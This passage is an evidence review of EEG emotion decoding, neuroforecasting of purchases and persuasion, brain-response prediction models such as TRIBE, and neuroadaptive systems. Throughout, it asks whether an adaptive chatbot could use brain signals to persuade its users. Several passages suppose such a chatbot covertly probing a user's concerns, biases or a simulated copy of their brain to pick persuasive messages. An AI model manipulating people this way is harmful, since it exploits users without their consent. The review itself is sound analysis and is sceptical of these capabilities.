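| Different people in training and test | 0.500 | 0.484 |

When the model was tested only on people absent from its training data, it could no longer decode emotion. The same features could identify which of the 32 viewers a recording came from 99.8% of the time. Identity helps because some people rate most videos as pleasant, so a model that identifies them can predict "pleasant" and usually be right. A predictor that used only each person's rating habits, with no EEG, scored between 0.60 and 0.68 across DEAP and DREAMER.

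A decoder can use a person's identity as a shortcut to predict their emotion ratings in DEAP, because people's rating habits differ, but not in SEED, where everyone watches the same clips with the same labels. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ruled out this shortcut for emotion recognition in general, on the grounds that knowing who someone is does not reveal what they are feeling at the moment.

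### Recognising the video

In SEED and FACED, every clip has one fixed emotion label, and the people in the test data watch the same clips as the people in the training data. A decoder could therefore get the label right by recognizing the clip, perhaps from the brain's response to its cuts and sounds, without detecting the emotion itself. Testing on people who aren't in the training data doesn't prevent this.

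Xu and Plataniotis checked three published decoders, CLISA, MSHCL and DAEST, for this kind of memorization. They began with a version of FACED that has 24 clips, half positive and half negative. Random guessing would identify the clip someone was watching 4.17% of the time, or 8.33% if the choice were narrowed to the 12 clips with the right emotion. A simple classifier using DAEST's internal representation of the EEG identified the clip 58.54% of the time.

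They then measured how much the decoders depended on this. They retrained the last stage of each decoder with some people and some clips excluded, then tested it on the excluded people, first with clips used in training and then with the excluded clips. DAEST scored 81.76% on the clips used in training and 61.01% on the new ones, a loss of 20.75 points.

The loss needs a correction, because the test procedure itself affects the scores. To find out by how much, Xu and Plataniotis scrambled the training labels, so that there was nothing real to learn, and ran everything again. DAEST should then have scored 50% on both kinds of clip. Instead it scored 54.73% on familiar clips and 60.10% on new ones. Each decoder's software keeps the round of training that scores best on the test data, the practice that Suo and colleagues studied, and luck helps more when the test set is small, as it was for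 the new clips. The corrected loss is therefore

(81.76 − 61.01) − (54.73 − 60.10) = 20.75 + 5.37 = 26.12 points

The results for all three decoders on these clips are:

| Decoder | Familiar clips | New clips | New clips, scrambled labels | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.72% | 60.21% | 61.71% | 17.90 |
| MSHCL | 76.42% | 74.02% | 58.37% | 5.35 |
| DAEST | 81.76% | 61.01% | 60.10% | 26.12 |

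DAEST scored highest on familiar clips, but on new clips it did less than one point better with real labels than with scrambled ones. CLISA did slightly worse with real labels. MSHCL did almost 16 points better, so it seems to have learned something about emotion that carries over to new people and new videos.

The corrected loss ranged from 2 to 44 points across the datasets and decoders that Xu and Plataniotis compared. MSHCL lost the least and DAEST the most, both on FACED's full set of nine emotions. On SEED, CLISA and DAEST score about 85% in the ordinary test, and each lost about 12 points. The true losses may be larger, because earlier training had already exposed the main part of each decoder to every clip. Xu and Plataniotis did not test the two decoders with accuracies above 90%, so it is unknown how much of those scores comes from memorization.

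A video app would gain nothing from a decoder that recognises videos, since the app already knows which one it is playing.

### What survives strict tests

Pandilova and colleagues report that results for new people on DEAP mostly fall between 51% and 70%. *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* re-tested standard models, which scored at the bottom of that range and all did worse than a program that always gives the more common answer. To improve on these results, Pandilova and colleagues adjusted each new person's data to a common scale and tested ten combinations of models and features. Their best scores were 0.609 for valence and 0.587 for arousal, which are slightly inflated because they are the best of ten.

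Accuracy has a low ceiling partly because people's brains differ in the direction of the effect as well as its size. In a given individual, about 40% of the features changed in the opposite direction from most people's as feelings grew stronger or more pleasant. Pandilova and colleagues compared results person by person and found that the traditional sign of valence, the difference in alpha power between the left and right front of the head, was not a reliable marker. Scores for individuals ranged from below chance to about 0.8. This resembles the case in the last section where a decoder works for half the audience and is wrong about the other half, so averaging more readings makes the results worse.

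Training a decoder on the person who will use it raised the valence score on DEAP from 0.560 to 0.652, although only 59% of people benefited. It made no reliable difference for arousal on DEAP or for either measure on DREAMER. Adding up to 20 labelled trials from a new person to a general model raised the score by only 0.03 to 0.05. A decoder that used heart rate, skin conductance, breathing, muscle activity and skin temperature without EEG scored 0.540 for valence, and adding these signals to EEG brought no detectable improvement.

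Researchers now hope to decode emotion more accurately with EEG foundation models, which learn general patterns from large collections of unlabelled recordings before being adapted to a particular task. In *Masked Generative-Contrastive Representation Learning for Cross-Dataset EEG-Based Emotion Recognition*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven such models, including their own, on one-second segments of EEG from people who were not in the training data. The models scored between 32% and 41% with four emotions to choose from, where guessing would score 25%, and between 27% and 35% with five. These people had watched the same video clips as the people in the training data, so even these low scores may partly reflect recognition of the clips rather than of emotion.

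Other benchmarks show similar results. In *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), the model CBraMod averaged 53.6% accuracy on SEED's three emotions, where guessing gets 33%, but its accuracy for individual new people ranged from 36.5% to 69.0%. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), most models scored between 15% and 20% on FACED's nine emotions, where guessing gets 11%, though one reached 48%. Some of that accuracy may come from recognizing the videos if the benchmark splits FACED as *NeuroOnline* (2026) describes, with different people but the same clips in training and test. The closest of these tests to a social media feed was a two-way task using recordings from people watching short videos, and every model scored between 50% and 51% on it.

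### Consumer headsets and live use

All the datasets behind these results came from laboratory caps with wet electrodes or dozens of sensors, except DREAMER, which was recorded with an Emotiv EPOC, a wireless headset with 14 electrodes. When Pandilova and colleagues shuffled overlapping pieces of DREAMER's recordings, their model scored 0.755 for valence and 0.784 for arousal, higher than on DEAP, but it did no better than guessing with new people.

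Headbands have done better on tasks that don't involve emotion. In *BrainCodes*, Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026) ran what they believe is the first systematic comparison of EEG foundation models on consumer devices, including the four-electrode Muse headband that NeuroChat uses. Their model scored 59% at telling apart three kinds of imagined movement, where guessing would score 33%. It scored 82% at telling apart three mental states, but that dataset has only four people, and results varied so much that the researchers called the comparison between the leading models a tie.

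*Practical flow state detection* (2026) used portable headbands to detect flow, a state of deep absorption in a task. Accuracy was 97% when the researchers split the data at random but at most 82.75% when they tested on new people, with some individuals as low as 56%. The 82.75% is still well above most of the emotion results. In one of the two datasets, the fastest brain rhythms, known as gamma, were the most informative. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (Razmara, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) warns that muscles are a common source of gamma activity. Even slight facial tension can spread across many electrodes, so a headband may detect flow partly from how still the face is.

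A live system also lacks information that researchers usually have. Weng and colleagues, for example, used only the last 30 seconds of each clip, when they expected emotions to be strongest. A chatbot would have no advance information about when its user's emotions would peak. Few studies have tried to decode emotion live. Khan and colleagues cite one survey in which 4.58% of papers from 2019 to 2023 focused on it, and another where the share was 8%.

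### Mood from implanted electrodes

In 2018, Omid Sani, Maryam Shanechi and colleagues published the first demonstration that recordings from inside the skull could track mood over several days. They studied seven people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. From time to time, the patients answered a questionnaire about how they felt. The researchers built a separate decoder for each patient that could track changes in that patient's answers. The decoders mostly used signals from the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion and memory.

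Another 2018 study, by Lowry Kirkby, Vikaas Sohal and colleagues, found that in 13 of 21 patients, worse mood coincided with more variable coordination between the amygdala and the hippocampus, a nearby structure important for memory. In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues reported on a woman with severe depression whose symptoms coincided with a particular rhythm in her amygdala. An implant treated her by stimulating another part of her brain when it detected the rhythm. In 2023, Sankaraleengam Alagapan and colleagues used recordings from six patients with deep brain stimulators to distinguish depression from recovery.

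These results are stronger evidence that brain activity reveals mood than anything from a headband. But they come from a small number of ill patients, and the decoders tracked moods that changed over hours, days or weeks. Knowing that someone has had a bad week could help a persuader decide when to approach them, but it would not show how they reacted to the last thing the persuader said.

### Whether emotions have brain signatures

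Psychologists disagree about whether emotions have consistent signatures in brain activity. Lisa Feldman Barrett of Northeastern University argues that they don't. In her theory, the brain constructs each instance of an emotion from general-purpose processes to suit the situation, so the fear of a spider and the fear of losing a job need not share any pattern of activity. In 2012, Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues pooled the results of many brain-imaging studies and found little evidence that any region was consistently and specifically linked to one emotion.

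Other researchers looked for patterns spread across many regions. In 2015, Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar used fMRI to scan 32 people while films and music put them into seven different states. Their model identified the state in new people 37% of the time, against 14% for guessing. The same year, Luke Chang, Tor Wager and colleagues found an fMRI pattern that could distinguish the pictures new people rated most negative from those they rated least negative with 93.5% accuracy.

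Barrett and her colleagues accept that such models can classify emotions but deny that this reveals a signature. A pattern that works on average may not occur in full in anybody's brain, just as no family has 2.4 children. The EEG results partly fit her view. She would expect features to reverse from person to person, and she would expect some of the drop in accuracy on new videos, since joy at a wedding may differ from joy at a winning goal. But the results can't settle the dispute, because differences in skull thickness and electrode position could hide a consistent pattern from EEG even if one exists.

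A persuader can use any signal that predicts which message is more likely to work, whether or not it corresponds to an emotion that psychologists would recognise. The dispute over whether emotions have brain patterns shared across people matters mainly because it affects how hard such a signal would be to find. If they do, a company could train a decoder on volunteers and use it on a stranger the first time they put on a headband, provided that scalp electrodes can pick up what the scanners found. If Barrett is right, the company would have to train the decoder on each wearer separately, in situations similar to the ones where it planned to use it.

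That would take far more than 20 labelled trials per person. But an app could train the decoder on what its users buy, skip or keep watching, without asking them to rate their feelings or ever naming an emotion. A frown detected by a forehead electrode would then be as useful as a brain rhythm, although a camera could detect it too. DEAP, SEED and FACED cannot show whether training on behaviour would work, because their labels describe what people felt or watched, not what they did next.

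## Whether brain responses predict what people will choose or believe

The main evidence that brain activity can predict what people do next, as well as how they feel, comes from neuroforecasting. This method uses the brain responses of a small sample to predict how a large population will respond.

### How a neuroforecast works

Researchers typically show 20 to 50 volunteers the same songs, advertisements or funding appeals while recording their brain activity. For each item, they average the activity in a chosen brain region across the volunteers. They then compare these averages with how the items did outside the laboratory, such as how many copies a song sold. When this method works, researchers can predict which songs will sell better but not who will buy them.

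Two of the most frequently measured brain regions are the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex. The nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain, becomes active when people anticipate a reward. *From metric to model* (Ramsøy, 2026) describes an early fMRI study in which activity in this region predicted a purchase moments before the person consciously committed to it. The medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, becomes involved slightly later, as people combine their first reaction with memories, context and what the option means to them.

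Asking people what they think is cheaper than scanning them, so scans are worth having only if they improve a forecast that already uses people's own answers or choices. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) tested this twice in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, using scans from two earlier experiments. In one, 37 people decided whether to fund crowdfunding projects, and in the other, 40 people decided whether to watch online videos. The researchers then offered the same kinds of choice to larger groups online, 2,956 people for the projects and 992 for the videos. The table shows how much of the variation in online popularity each forecast explained.

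| Forecast based on | Crowdfunding projects | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' own choices | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Volunteers' brain activity | 25.2% | 21.6% |
| Both | 31.1% | 22.7% |

Brain activity improved the predictions a lot in both experiments, but only the nucleus accumbens made a statistically significant contribution. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted the volunteers' choices but not those of the online groups.

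Genevsky and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts held for people unlike the volunteers. They sorted the online participants by how closely they matched the volunteers on six demographic measures, then compared the closest quarter with the most distant quarter. In the crowdfunding experiment, the volunteers' choices predicted the choices of the closest quarter but not the most distant. Nucleus accumbens activity predicted both groups' choices about equally well, with standardised coefficients of 0.61 and 0.64. The videos are weaker evidence for this contrast, because the volunteers' choices explained only half of one percent of the variation and did not predict even the closest quarter's choices.

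Knutson and Genevsky (2018) had already suggested why brain activity might carry over better than choices do. People's first emotional reactions to an option may be fairly similar, while their later deliberation differs more. Genevsky and colleagues express this by splitting the value U of an option to one person into two parts:

U = V_a + V_i

Here V_a is the value that people share and V_i is the value specific to that person. As the theory predicts, nucleus accumbens responses to the same items were more similar across volunteers than prefrontal responses were.

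A small sample can be enough for a forecast because averaging cancels out much of the variation in personal tastes. Suppose that the variance of personal tastes is four times that of shared appeal. One person's preferences then correlate with the population average at only 1/√5, or about 0.45. Averaging 25 people raises the correlation to 1/√(1 + 4/25), or about 0.93. When Genevsky and colleagues repeated their analysis with fewer volunteers, the nucleus accumbens forecast typically became significant at 14 people for the projects and 23 for the videos.

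The same arithmetic limits how useful a neuroforecast is for persuading one particular person. In the example, even a perfect forecast of the population's preferences would correlate at only 0.45 with that person's preferences. A chatbot adapting to its user needs to estimate V_i, which neuroforecasters deliberately average out.

### Scans against surveys in the supermarket

Crowdfunding choices in an online study differ from ordinary shopping. *Does fMRI Data Improve Predictions of Product Adoption by Store Managers*, by Paulo Albuquerque of the business school INSEAD and colleagues, tested forecasts against real sales of 56 food and drink products at a German chain with nearly 7,000 stores. The researchers scanned 44 people while they looked at the products and their prices. The participants could also buy the products with money from the researchers, so their choices had consequences.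 The researchers separately surveyed 1,451 customers chosen to represent the chain's shoppers.

Store managers chose whether to stock a product before shoppers could choose whether to buy it. Dolan (2026) reports in *Can brain scans help retailers predict grocery sales?* that surveys predicted the managers' decisions better than brain scans, which did poorly. Adding the surveys to data on prices and promotions cut the forecasting error by 11.3%. The most useful survey question was whether other people would buy the product, which is close to what a manager has to judge.

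For sales per store, the scans did better than the surveys. Adding scans to market data improved forecast accuracy by about 18% over market data alone. This is a different comparison from the last row of Genevsky's table, which shows the gain from adding scans to a survey.

*When Brain Scans Beat Surveys (and When They Don’t)*, the researchers' own account in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that the advantage was largest, and statistically significant, for products that consumers rated as innovative. People could report fairly accurately whether they would buy familiar food, but were worse at predicting their response to something new. The researchers also estimated that scans alone could save the chain about €56,000 a year, while a study of 50 products would cost roughly €30,000. Combining scans with surveys could save about €225,000.

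Survey answers from the 44 people in the scanner predicted as well as answers from the 1,451 customers, so using a large representative sample did not improve the predictions here. A persuader who wants to know what will sell could start by surveying a few dozen people, which would make surveys even cheaper.

### Forecasting from the scalp

A headband can't record the nucleus accumbens as a scanner can, so forecasts from EEG are more relevant to consumer devices, but their record is weaker. In *Brain Scans Help Predict Ad Success*, from the Fuqua School of Business, one of the researchers who compared several ways to predict advertising success singled out fMRI but called the evidence preliminary. He added that they might not have had enough data to show what the other measures could do.

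Marketers who use EEG often rely on the left-right difference in frontal alpha power, known as frontal alpha asymmetry:

FAA = ln(alpha power on the right) − ln(alpha power on the left)

Alpha usually falls when the brain tissue beneath an electrode becomes more active, so a positive score suggests more activity on the left. Researchers interpret this as an urge to approach something, so the score might predict a purchase even though it was an unreliable sign of valence in Pandilova and colleagues' tests.

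In *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, Yun, Heaton and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 28 people while they watched 14 pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television programme on which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. Average asymmetry during a pitch correlated at 0.66 with the amount the entrepreneur raised. The viewers' predictions of whether each company would get a deal correlated at 0.46, which was not statistically significant.

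The study had 28 viewers, but this comparison has only 14 data points, one for each pitch. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.88 for the asymmetry result and from about −0.09 to 0.80 for the viewers' predictions. These intervals overlap so much that the study can't show that EEG was the better predictor. Seven of the pitches ended without a deal, so half of the amounts were presumably zero.

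Yun and colleagues call their design exploratory and estimated that, with 14 videos, they had only a 38% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. When a study has so little chance of detecting a real effect, the effects that reach significance tend to be overestimates.

They also compared 59 overlapping five-second windows to find when the signal was most predictive. Asymmetry about four to eight seconds into a pitch correlated with the interest of 497 people who watched the pitches online. The researchers had expected first impressions to matter, which makes this result more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards. But with 59 windows, about three would pass the usual significance test by chance even if asymmetry predicted nothing.

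Intersubject correlation, or how closely the viewers' brain signals rose and fell together, predicted which companies got a deal, most strongly 47 to 50 seconds into the pitch. It didn't predict the online group's interest, and asymmetry in these short windows didn't predict deals. With so few pitches, it's hard to tell whether the two measures capture different parts of persuasion or each matched a different outcome by chance.

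Other evidence on asymmetry is mixed. Yun and colleagues cite studies in which asymmetry predicted television audiences and the popularity of songs on Spotify. Ramsøy describes an experiment in which asymmetry in the much faster gamma rhythm predicted how much people would pay for products, but alpha asymmetry did not. That study was also small, used consumer equipment and has not yet been replicated, and some of its gamma signal may have come from facial muscles.

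### The size of the average effect

A small study can find a correlation of 0.66 by chance, so pooled data give a better idea of how much brain activity usually predicts. *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, by Christin Scholz, Hang-Yee Chan, Emily Falk and colleagues, is the largest pooled analysis of this kind. The researchers reprocessed the raw data from 16 fMRI experiments, with 572 participants and 739 messages. The messages included anti-smoking advertisements, film trailers and crowdfunding appeals, and the measures of success included clicks, donations and views.

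More effective messages tended to produce higher activity in the reward system, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and in the mentalizing system, a network that people use to think about what others think and feel. Mentalizing activity also helped predict a message's success with the public after the researchers accounted for what the scanned participants said about it. This supports Genevsky's finding that brain data can add information beyond people's own answers.

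The effect was small. The researchers estimated a Cohen's d of 0.22 for success with the public, according to Dolan (2026) in *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication*. By a common conversion, that is a correlation of about 0.11. Someone who used such a signal to choose between two random messages would pick the more effective one 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The decoder in the made-up campaign was considerably better, at 60%.

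That average covers very different messages, scanners and outcomes, so a forecast designed for one kind of message could do better. But the researchers can't yet explain why the link was stronger in some contexts than in others, so a persuader would have to test how well a forecast works in their own context.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick* reports that activity in emotion-related regions tracked how well messages worked on large audiences, but not how well they worked on the people being scanned. Scholz suggests that basic emotional responses may be more universal, which fits the idea of a shared V_a. The finding is discouraging for a system that reads one person's emotions to persuade that same person.

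### When a stronger reaction means a worse message

In one anti-smoking campaign, an adaptive persuader rewarded for provoking strong emotion would have favoured the wrong advertisements.

In *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources*, Schmälzle, Cooper and colleagues (2020) studied web banners from the American EX campaign, which invited smokers to click through to a website that would help them quit. People saw the banners more than 135 million times and clicked about 2 in every 1,000 times on average, but the click rate for the best banner was roughly seven times that for the worst. The researchers scanned 42 smokers while they watched the banners and compared their brain activity with patterns from earlier fMRI research. One pattern was the signature of negative emotion that Luke Chang and colleagues had developed using unpleasant pictures, and another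 came from people vividly imagining future events.

The more closely the brain response to a banner matched the negative-emotion pattern, the fewer clicks the banner got (r = −0.66). A closer match to the vividness pattern also went with fewer clicks (r = −0.53). A closer match to the positive-emotion pattern went with slightly more clicks, but this correlation wasn't statistically significant. Activity in the reward regions, which had forecast crowdfunding well, did not predict clicks.

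Schmälzle and colleagues suggest that the less successful banners made smokers imagine how hard it would be to quit. Ratings from a separate group of 44 smokers support this: banners that made them vividly imagine reasons not to quit got far fewer clicks (r = −0.81). This one survey question predicted clicks better than any of the brain measures. Adding the vividness scans to the ratings raised the share of variation in clicks explained from 65% to 73%, a significant but modest gain.

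Negative emotion does not always backfire. The researchers cite evidence that fear can make some health campaigns more effective, and clicking a banner is only a first step towards quitting. But the same brain response can predict success in one campaign and failure in another. A persuader's system could learn which outcome the response predicts, but only from a record of who clicked, donated or bought.

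The brain regions that predict persuasiveness can also vary between messages in a single campaign. Cohen, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness*, scanned people watching eight propaganda videos from the extremist group ISIS. Four presented joining as a path to individual glory, and four emphasised the oppression of Muslim communities. Afterwards, 34 of the viewers rated how much each video would help the group recruit.

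For the heroic videos, ratings were higher when activity in a viewer's ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens, rose and fell with other viewers' activity. For the social videos, ratings were higher when viewers' activity was similarly synchronized in the mentalizing network, especially in an upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex. If this result replicates, a single "persuasion score" from one region would misjudge some messages, and a persuader would need to know what kind of story they were telling before interpreting the signal.

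The effects were modest and the analysis was exploratory. How absorbed viewers said they felt in a video predicted their ratings much better than activity in the ventral striatum did. Viewers were also guessing how a video would affect potential recruits, and someone can find propaganda well made without becoming any more inclined to believe it.

### From ranking messages to adapting them

Neuroforecasters show finished messages to a group, analyse the brain recordings afterwards and rank the results. An adaptive chatbot would have to interpret a single response from one person in time to write its next sentence, so it could not use most of the methods that make forecasts work.

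Averaging is the hardest to replace, since it removes random noise as well as personal taste. But it can also hide differences between viewers, as Huskey, Turner and Weber (2020) point out in *Individual Differences in Brain Responses*, a study of anti-marijuana advertisements. People at high risk of using the drug had shown different brain responses from people at low risk, perhaps because the high-risk group was silently arguing against the message. An average of the two groups might describe neither. Huskey and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 28 people watching 32 advertisements and found that different viewer characteristics and reactions to the advertisements were associated with responses in different sets of brain regions. They hope such differences could help health campaigns tailor their messages, but they did not test tailored messages.

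Researchers calculate intersubject correlation by comparing one person's response to a video with other people's responses to the same video. They can't calculate it for a sentence that a chatbot has just written for one user, because nobody else has seen that sentence.

There is some evidence that brain responses can predict outcomes for individuals. In the pitch study, a viewer's asymmetry was related to that viewer's own interest in investing, but including it improved the statistical model only slightly. Schmälzle and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's brain responses to anti-smoking messages predicted whether they later smoked less or quit, in one case adding to what their own answers predicted. These results are more relevant to an adaptive persuader than sales forecasts because they concern individuals, but they don't show whether a different message would have worked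 better on the same person.

Forecasts from brain responses are correlational, so they don't show whether increasing reward activity would change a decision. Effective messages might activate the reward system because people already want what the messages offer. If so, adding music or an attractive face to a dull offer might increase reward activity without changing the decision. Scholz, Chan and Falk told Dolan that a major goal is to design messages that activate the reward and social systems and test whether this makes them more effective.

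### Predicting the response from the message alone

Such an experiment used to require scanning people's brains for every new message. Some AI models now predict the brain's response to a video, sound or text without measuring anyone. A persuader could write a thousand versions of an advertisement and use the model to pick the one with the most promising predicted response, without the target having to wear a sensor.

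Meta's TRIBE is the best-known model of this kind. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, describe the first version, which won a 2025 competition to predict fMRI responses to films. It works in three steps:

1. Existing AI models convert the words, images and sound of a clip into lists of numbers that represent their content.
2. A transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots, combines the three streams over time.
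3. The network outputs the predicted fMRI signal at thousands of points on the brain's surface, second by second.

*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model trained and tested on more than 1,000 hours of brain recordings from 720 people. For people and clips not used in its training, the model's predictions generally matched the group's average response better than most individual scans did. In the cleanest dataset, the correlation was close to 0.4, about twice that of a typical participant. The model also reproduced results from classic experiments, such as the brain's different responses to stories about emotional and physical pain.

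*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) runs the model in reverse, adjusting an input until the model predicts a strong response in a chosen brain region. A persuader would want to do this with a region that predicts choice, such as the nucleus accumbens. However, that region lies deep in the brain, where TRIBE v2's predictions are two to three times less accurate than at the surface.

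A model that predicts brain activity well may still predict behaviour poorly. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) used TRIBE to predict brain responses to the first minute of 48 YouTube videos. They combined the predictions into a single measure of how strongly the brain's surface would respond to each second, then compared it with YouTube's record of which moments viewers replayed most. After they adjusted for position in the video, since people often replay openings, the correlation was 0.058, which was indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.040 for loudness alone.

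Restricting the measure to particular networks on the brain's surface didn't help. A model trained on TRIBE's predictions reached a correlation of 0.47 on new videos, but once the researchers adjusted for position more carefully, it matched the replay pattern of an unrelated video just as well. The model had learned the typical shape of a replay curve rather than anything about a video's content.

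People can replay a moment without being persuaded by it, and all the videos were already popular, which makes differences harder to detect. The researchers also used a version of TRIBE that covered only the brain's surface, so they couldn't test the nucleus accumbens. The result is evidence against using overall predicted brain activity as a ready-made engagement score, but it doesn't show whether a better model of the reward system would be more useful.

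A more general problem is that predicted brain responses are computed entirely from the content. If a platform knows which videos people finished and which advertisements they clicked, it can train a model to predict those outcomes directly, without simulating a brain. Sahu and Pandey found a faint, borderline signal about which moments viewers replayed in the visual features that TRIBE takes in, but none in the predicted brain responses. They think training TRIBE to predict the average response may remove the variation that matters for behaviour.

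A simulated brain might be more useful when behavioural data are scarce, as with a new product or a political message that nobody has seen. The supermarket study found real scans most valuable in such cases. But the model would have to reproduce whatever made those scans informative.

Ramsøy, who is affiliated with the neuromarketing firm Neurons, thinks his field has rushed into such models before establishing what its measurements mean. He cites a comparison in which different vendors' "engagement" scores for the same advertisements had little or no correlation, so models trained on two of these scores would predict different things. He accepts that a model can forecast sales from a signal nobody understands, if researchers test the model on new data. But he objects to calling the output "memory" or "engagement" without evidence, since an advertiser may then rewrite a campaign to improve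 a number with no clear meaning.

All these predictions describe an average viewer unless someone adapts the model to a particular person. d'Ascoli and colleagues did this for TRIBE v2 with at most an hour of each person's fMRI data, and the predictions improved significantly. A persuader with such a model could test messages on a simulation of that person long after the recording ended, so taking off the sensor would not prevent it. For now, the recording requires a scanner, and predicting someone's brain activity more accurately is not the same as predicting what they will believe.

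## Experiments in which machines adapt to brain signals

The forecasts in the last section came from recordings that researchers analysed afterwards. In a smaller group of experiments, a machine changes its behaviour while the person is still wearing the sensor, then measures the brain's response to the change. Most of these machines move cursors, draw pictures or teach, and none is designed to win an argument, but the experiments are the best evidence on whether this loop of adapting and measuring works at all.

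### A cursor that found its target without being told

The founding demonstration was *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016). Volunteers watched a red dot jump to a neighbouring point on a 16-point grid every three seconds. After each jump, they pressed one key if the move was acceptable for reaching a target in one corner and another if it wasn't. The software steered the dot using only their EEG, not the key presses.

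A jump towards the target fits what the viewer expects, and a jump away from it doesn't. The difference shows up in the EEG after about 180 milliseconds, and it grows with the angle between the jump and the direction of the target. The experiment used this response as follows:

1. Each volunteer watched 600 random jumps while wearing a cap with 64 electrodes. A decoder learned to distinguish the responses to jumps straight at the target from the responses to jumps at least 135 degrees off course.
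2. In the live test, the dot began by choosing its direction at random.
3. After each jump, the decoder classified the brain response as "correct" or "incorrect".
4. The software made the dot more likely to repeat moves in directions that the decoder had classified as correct, and less likely to repeat the others.
5. The dot jumped again, and the cycle continued until it reached the target.

Nineteen people took part, and 16 went on to the live test. The researchers compared the brain-guided dot with one that moved at random and with a simulated one that received perfect feedback. The table shows the median number of jumps each dot needed to reach the target.

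| Grid | Random movement | Guided by EEG | Perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 | 90 | 23 | 14 |

On the small grid, the EEG closed 82% of the gap between random movement and perfect feedback:

(27 − 13) / (27 − 10) = 0.82

On the large grid it closed 88% of the gap, although the decoder had no training data from that grid.

People may move their eyes differently after good and bad jumps, so a decoder could have relied on eye movements. But when the researchers traced the signal to its likely sources, most of it came from the medial prefrontal cortex.

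The volunteers did not know that their judgements influenced the dot, but they knew they were in an EEG experiment and were deliberately judging every jump. Someone watching the dot idly might produce a weaker response, or none that a decoder could use.

### How weak readings add up

A single reading from a system like this is often wrong. *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* says accuracy for one event is typically 65% to 95%. When Mihić Zidar and colleagues rebuilt the grid task for two volunteers, their decoder was right 67.4% of the time for one and 64.1% for the other. Guessing would rarely have scored above 56.2%.

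The cursor can cope with such readings because the software links each one to the jump that caused it. Approval of a jump to the north-east and disapproval of a jump to the south-west both suggest a target in the north-east. Suppose the target is equally likely to be in either of those corners and the decoder is right 65% of the time. The odds that it is in the north-east are then

odds = (0.65 / 0.35)^(readings for north-east − readings for south-west)

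If the target is in the north-east, ten jumps along that diagonal would on average produce 6.5 readings in favour of the north-east and 3.5 against. That difference of three gives odds of about 6 to 1. After twenty jumps, the expected difference is six and the odds are about 41 to 1. Zander's software used a simpler rule but benefited from repetition in the same way.

Like the majority vote in the made-up campaign, this calculation assumes independent errors. That assumption is more plausible here than for a continuous engagement score, because each jump produces its own brief response. But a decoder poorly matched to someone's brain would still make the same errors repeatedly.

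The cursor's task was also easier than persuasion in several ways. Two reliable yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one corner out of four. The target didn't move, every jump had an exact starting time, and a wrong jump wasted three seconds.

The jumps in this experiment were random, but the viewer's brain response to each one also gave the system information about the viewer. Zander and colleagues suggested that a future system could choose stimuli, which they called probes, to fill the largest gap in its model of a person. As an example, they described an electronic book that detects which events a reader enjoys and changes the following pages to suit, without the reader needing to know that the system exists.

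A chatbot could probe a user's concerns by mentioning taxes, then crime, then schools, and recording which topic produced the strongest brain response. The user would reveal this without being openly asked. Judging by *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, the information would be crude, since that study could detect that a word was morally charged but not whether the reader agreed with the comment. Even so, knowing which subjects matter to someone would help a persuader decide where to begin.

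Zander and colleagues warned that neuroadaptive systems are "systems with an agenda" and that designers should make sure the agenda doesn't work against the user. They also worried about consent, because the systems can rely on responses that people produce automatically. The DFG, Germany's national research funder, published the final report of a follow-up project, *The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing*. The project found that software could decode people's value judgements without their awareness. Its researchers concluded that neuroadaptive systems are becoming more autonomous, that probing could make them more so, and that this might threaten human agency.

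### Pictures that follow the brain's response

A grid offers only a few directions, but an image generator can vary a picture in practically unlimited ways, which brings the method closer to advertising.

Researchers in Helsinki were among the first to connect brain signals to an image generator. In *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories*, Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2020) used a person's brain signals as feedback so that the generator would produce new pictures matching what the person had in mind. In 2021, Michiel Spapé and colleagues applied the idea to attractiveness. According to the University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, they showed 30 volunteers artificial portraits one at a time and asked them to pay attention to the faces they found attractive. A decoder learned from the volunteers' brain signals which faces these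 were, and the generator then made new faces with similar features. In a blind test, the new faces matched the volunteers' tastes more than 80% of the time.

Spapé compared the procedure to the dating app Tinder, except that the volunteers only had to look. But they had been told to look for attractive faces, and faces that someone is searching for stand out and produce a larger brain response. The decoder may therefore have detected that a face matched what the volunteer was looking for, more than attraction itself. People scrolling through a feed have no such instruction. A dating app can also learn its users' tastes from their swipes, without any sensor.

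Spapé hoped the method might also identify stereotypes or implicit bias, according to Neuroscience News' *Beauty is in the Brain of the Beholder*. Knowing someone's biases could be more useful to a persuader than knowing their taste in faces, because people may not admit to a prejudice or may not know they have it.

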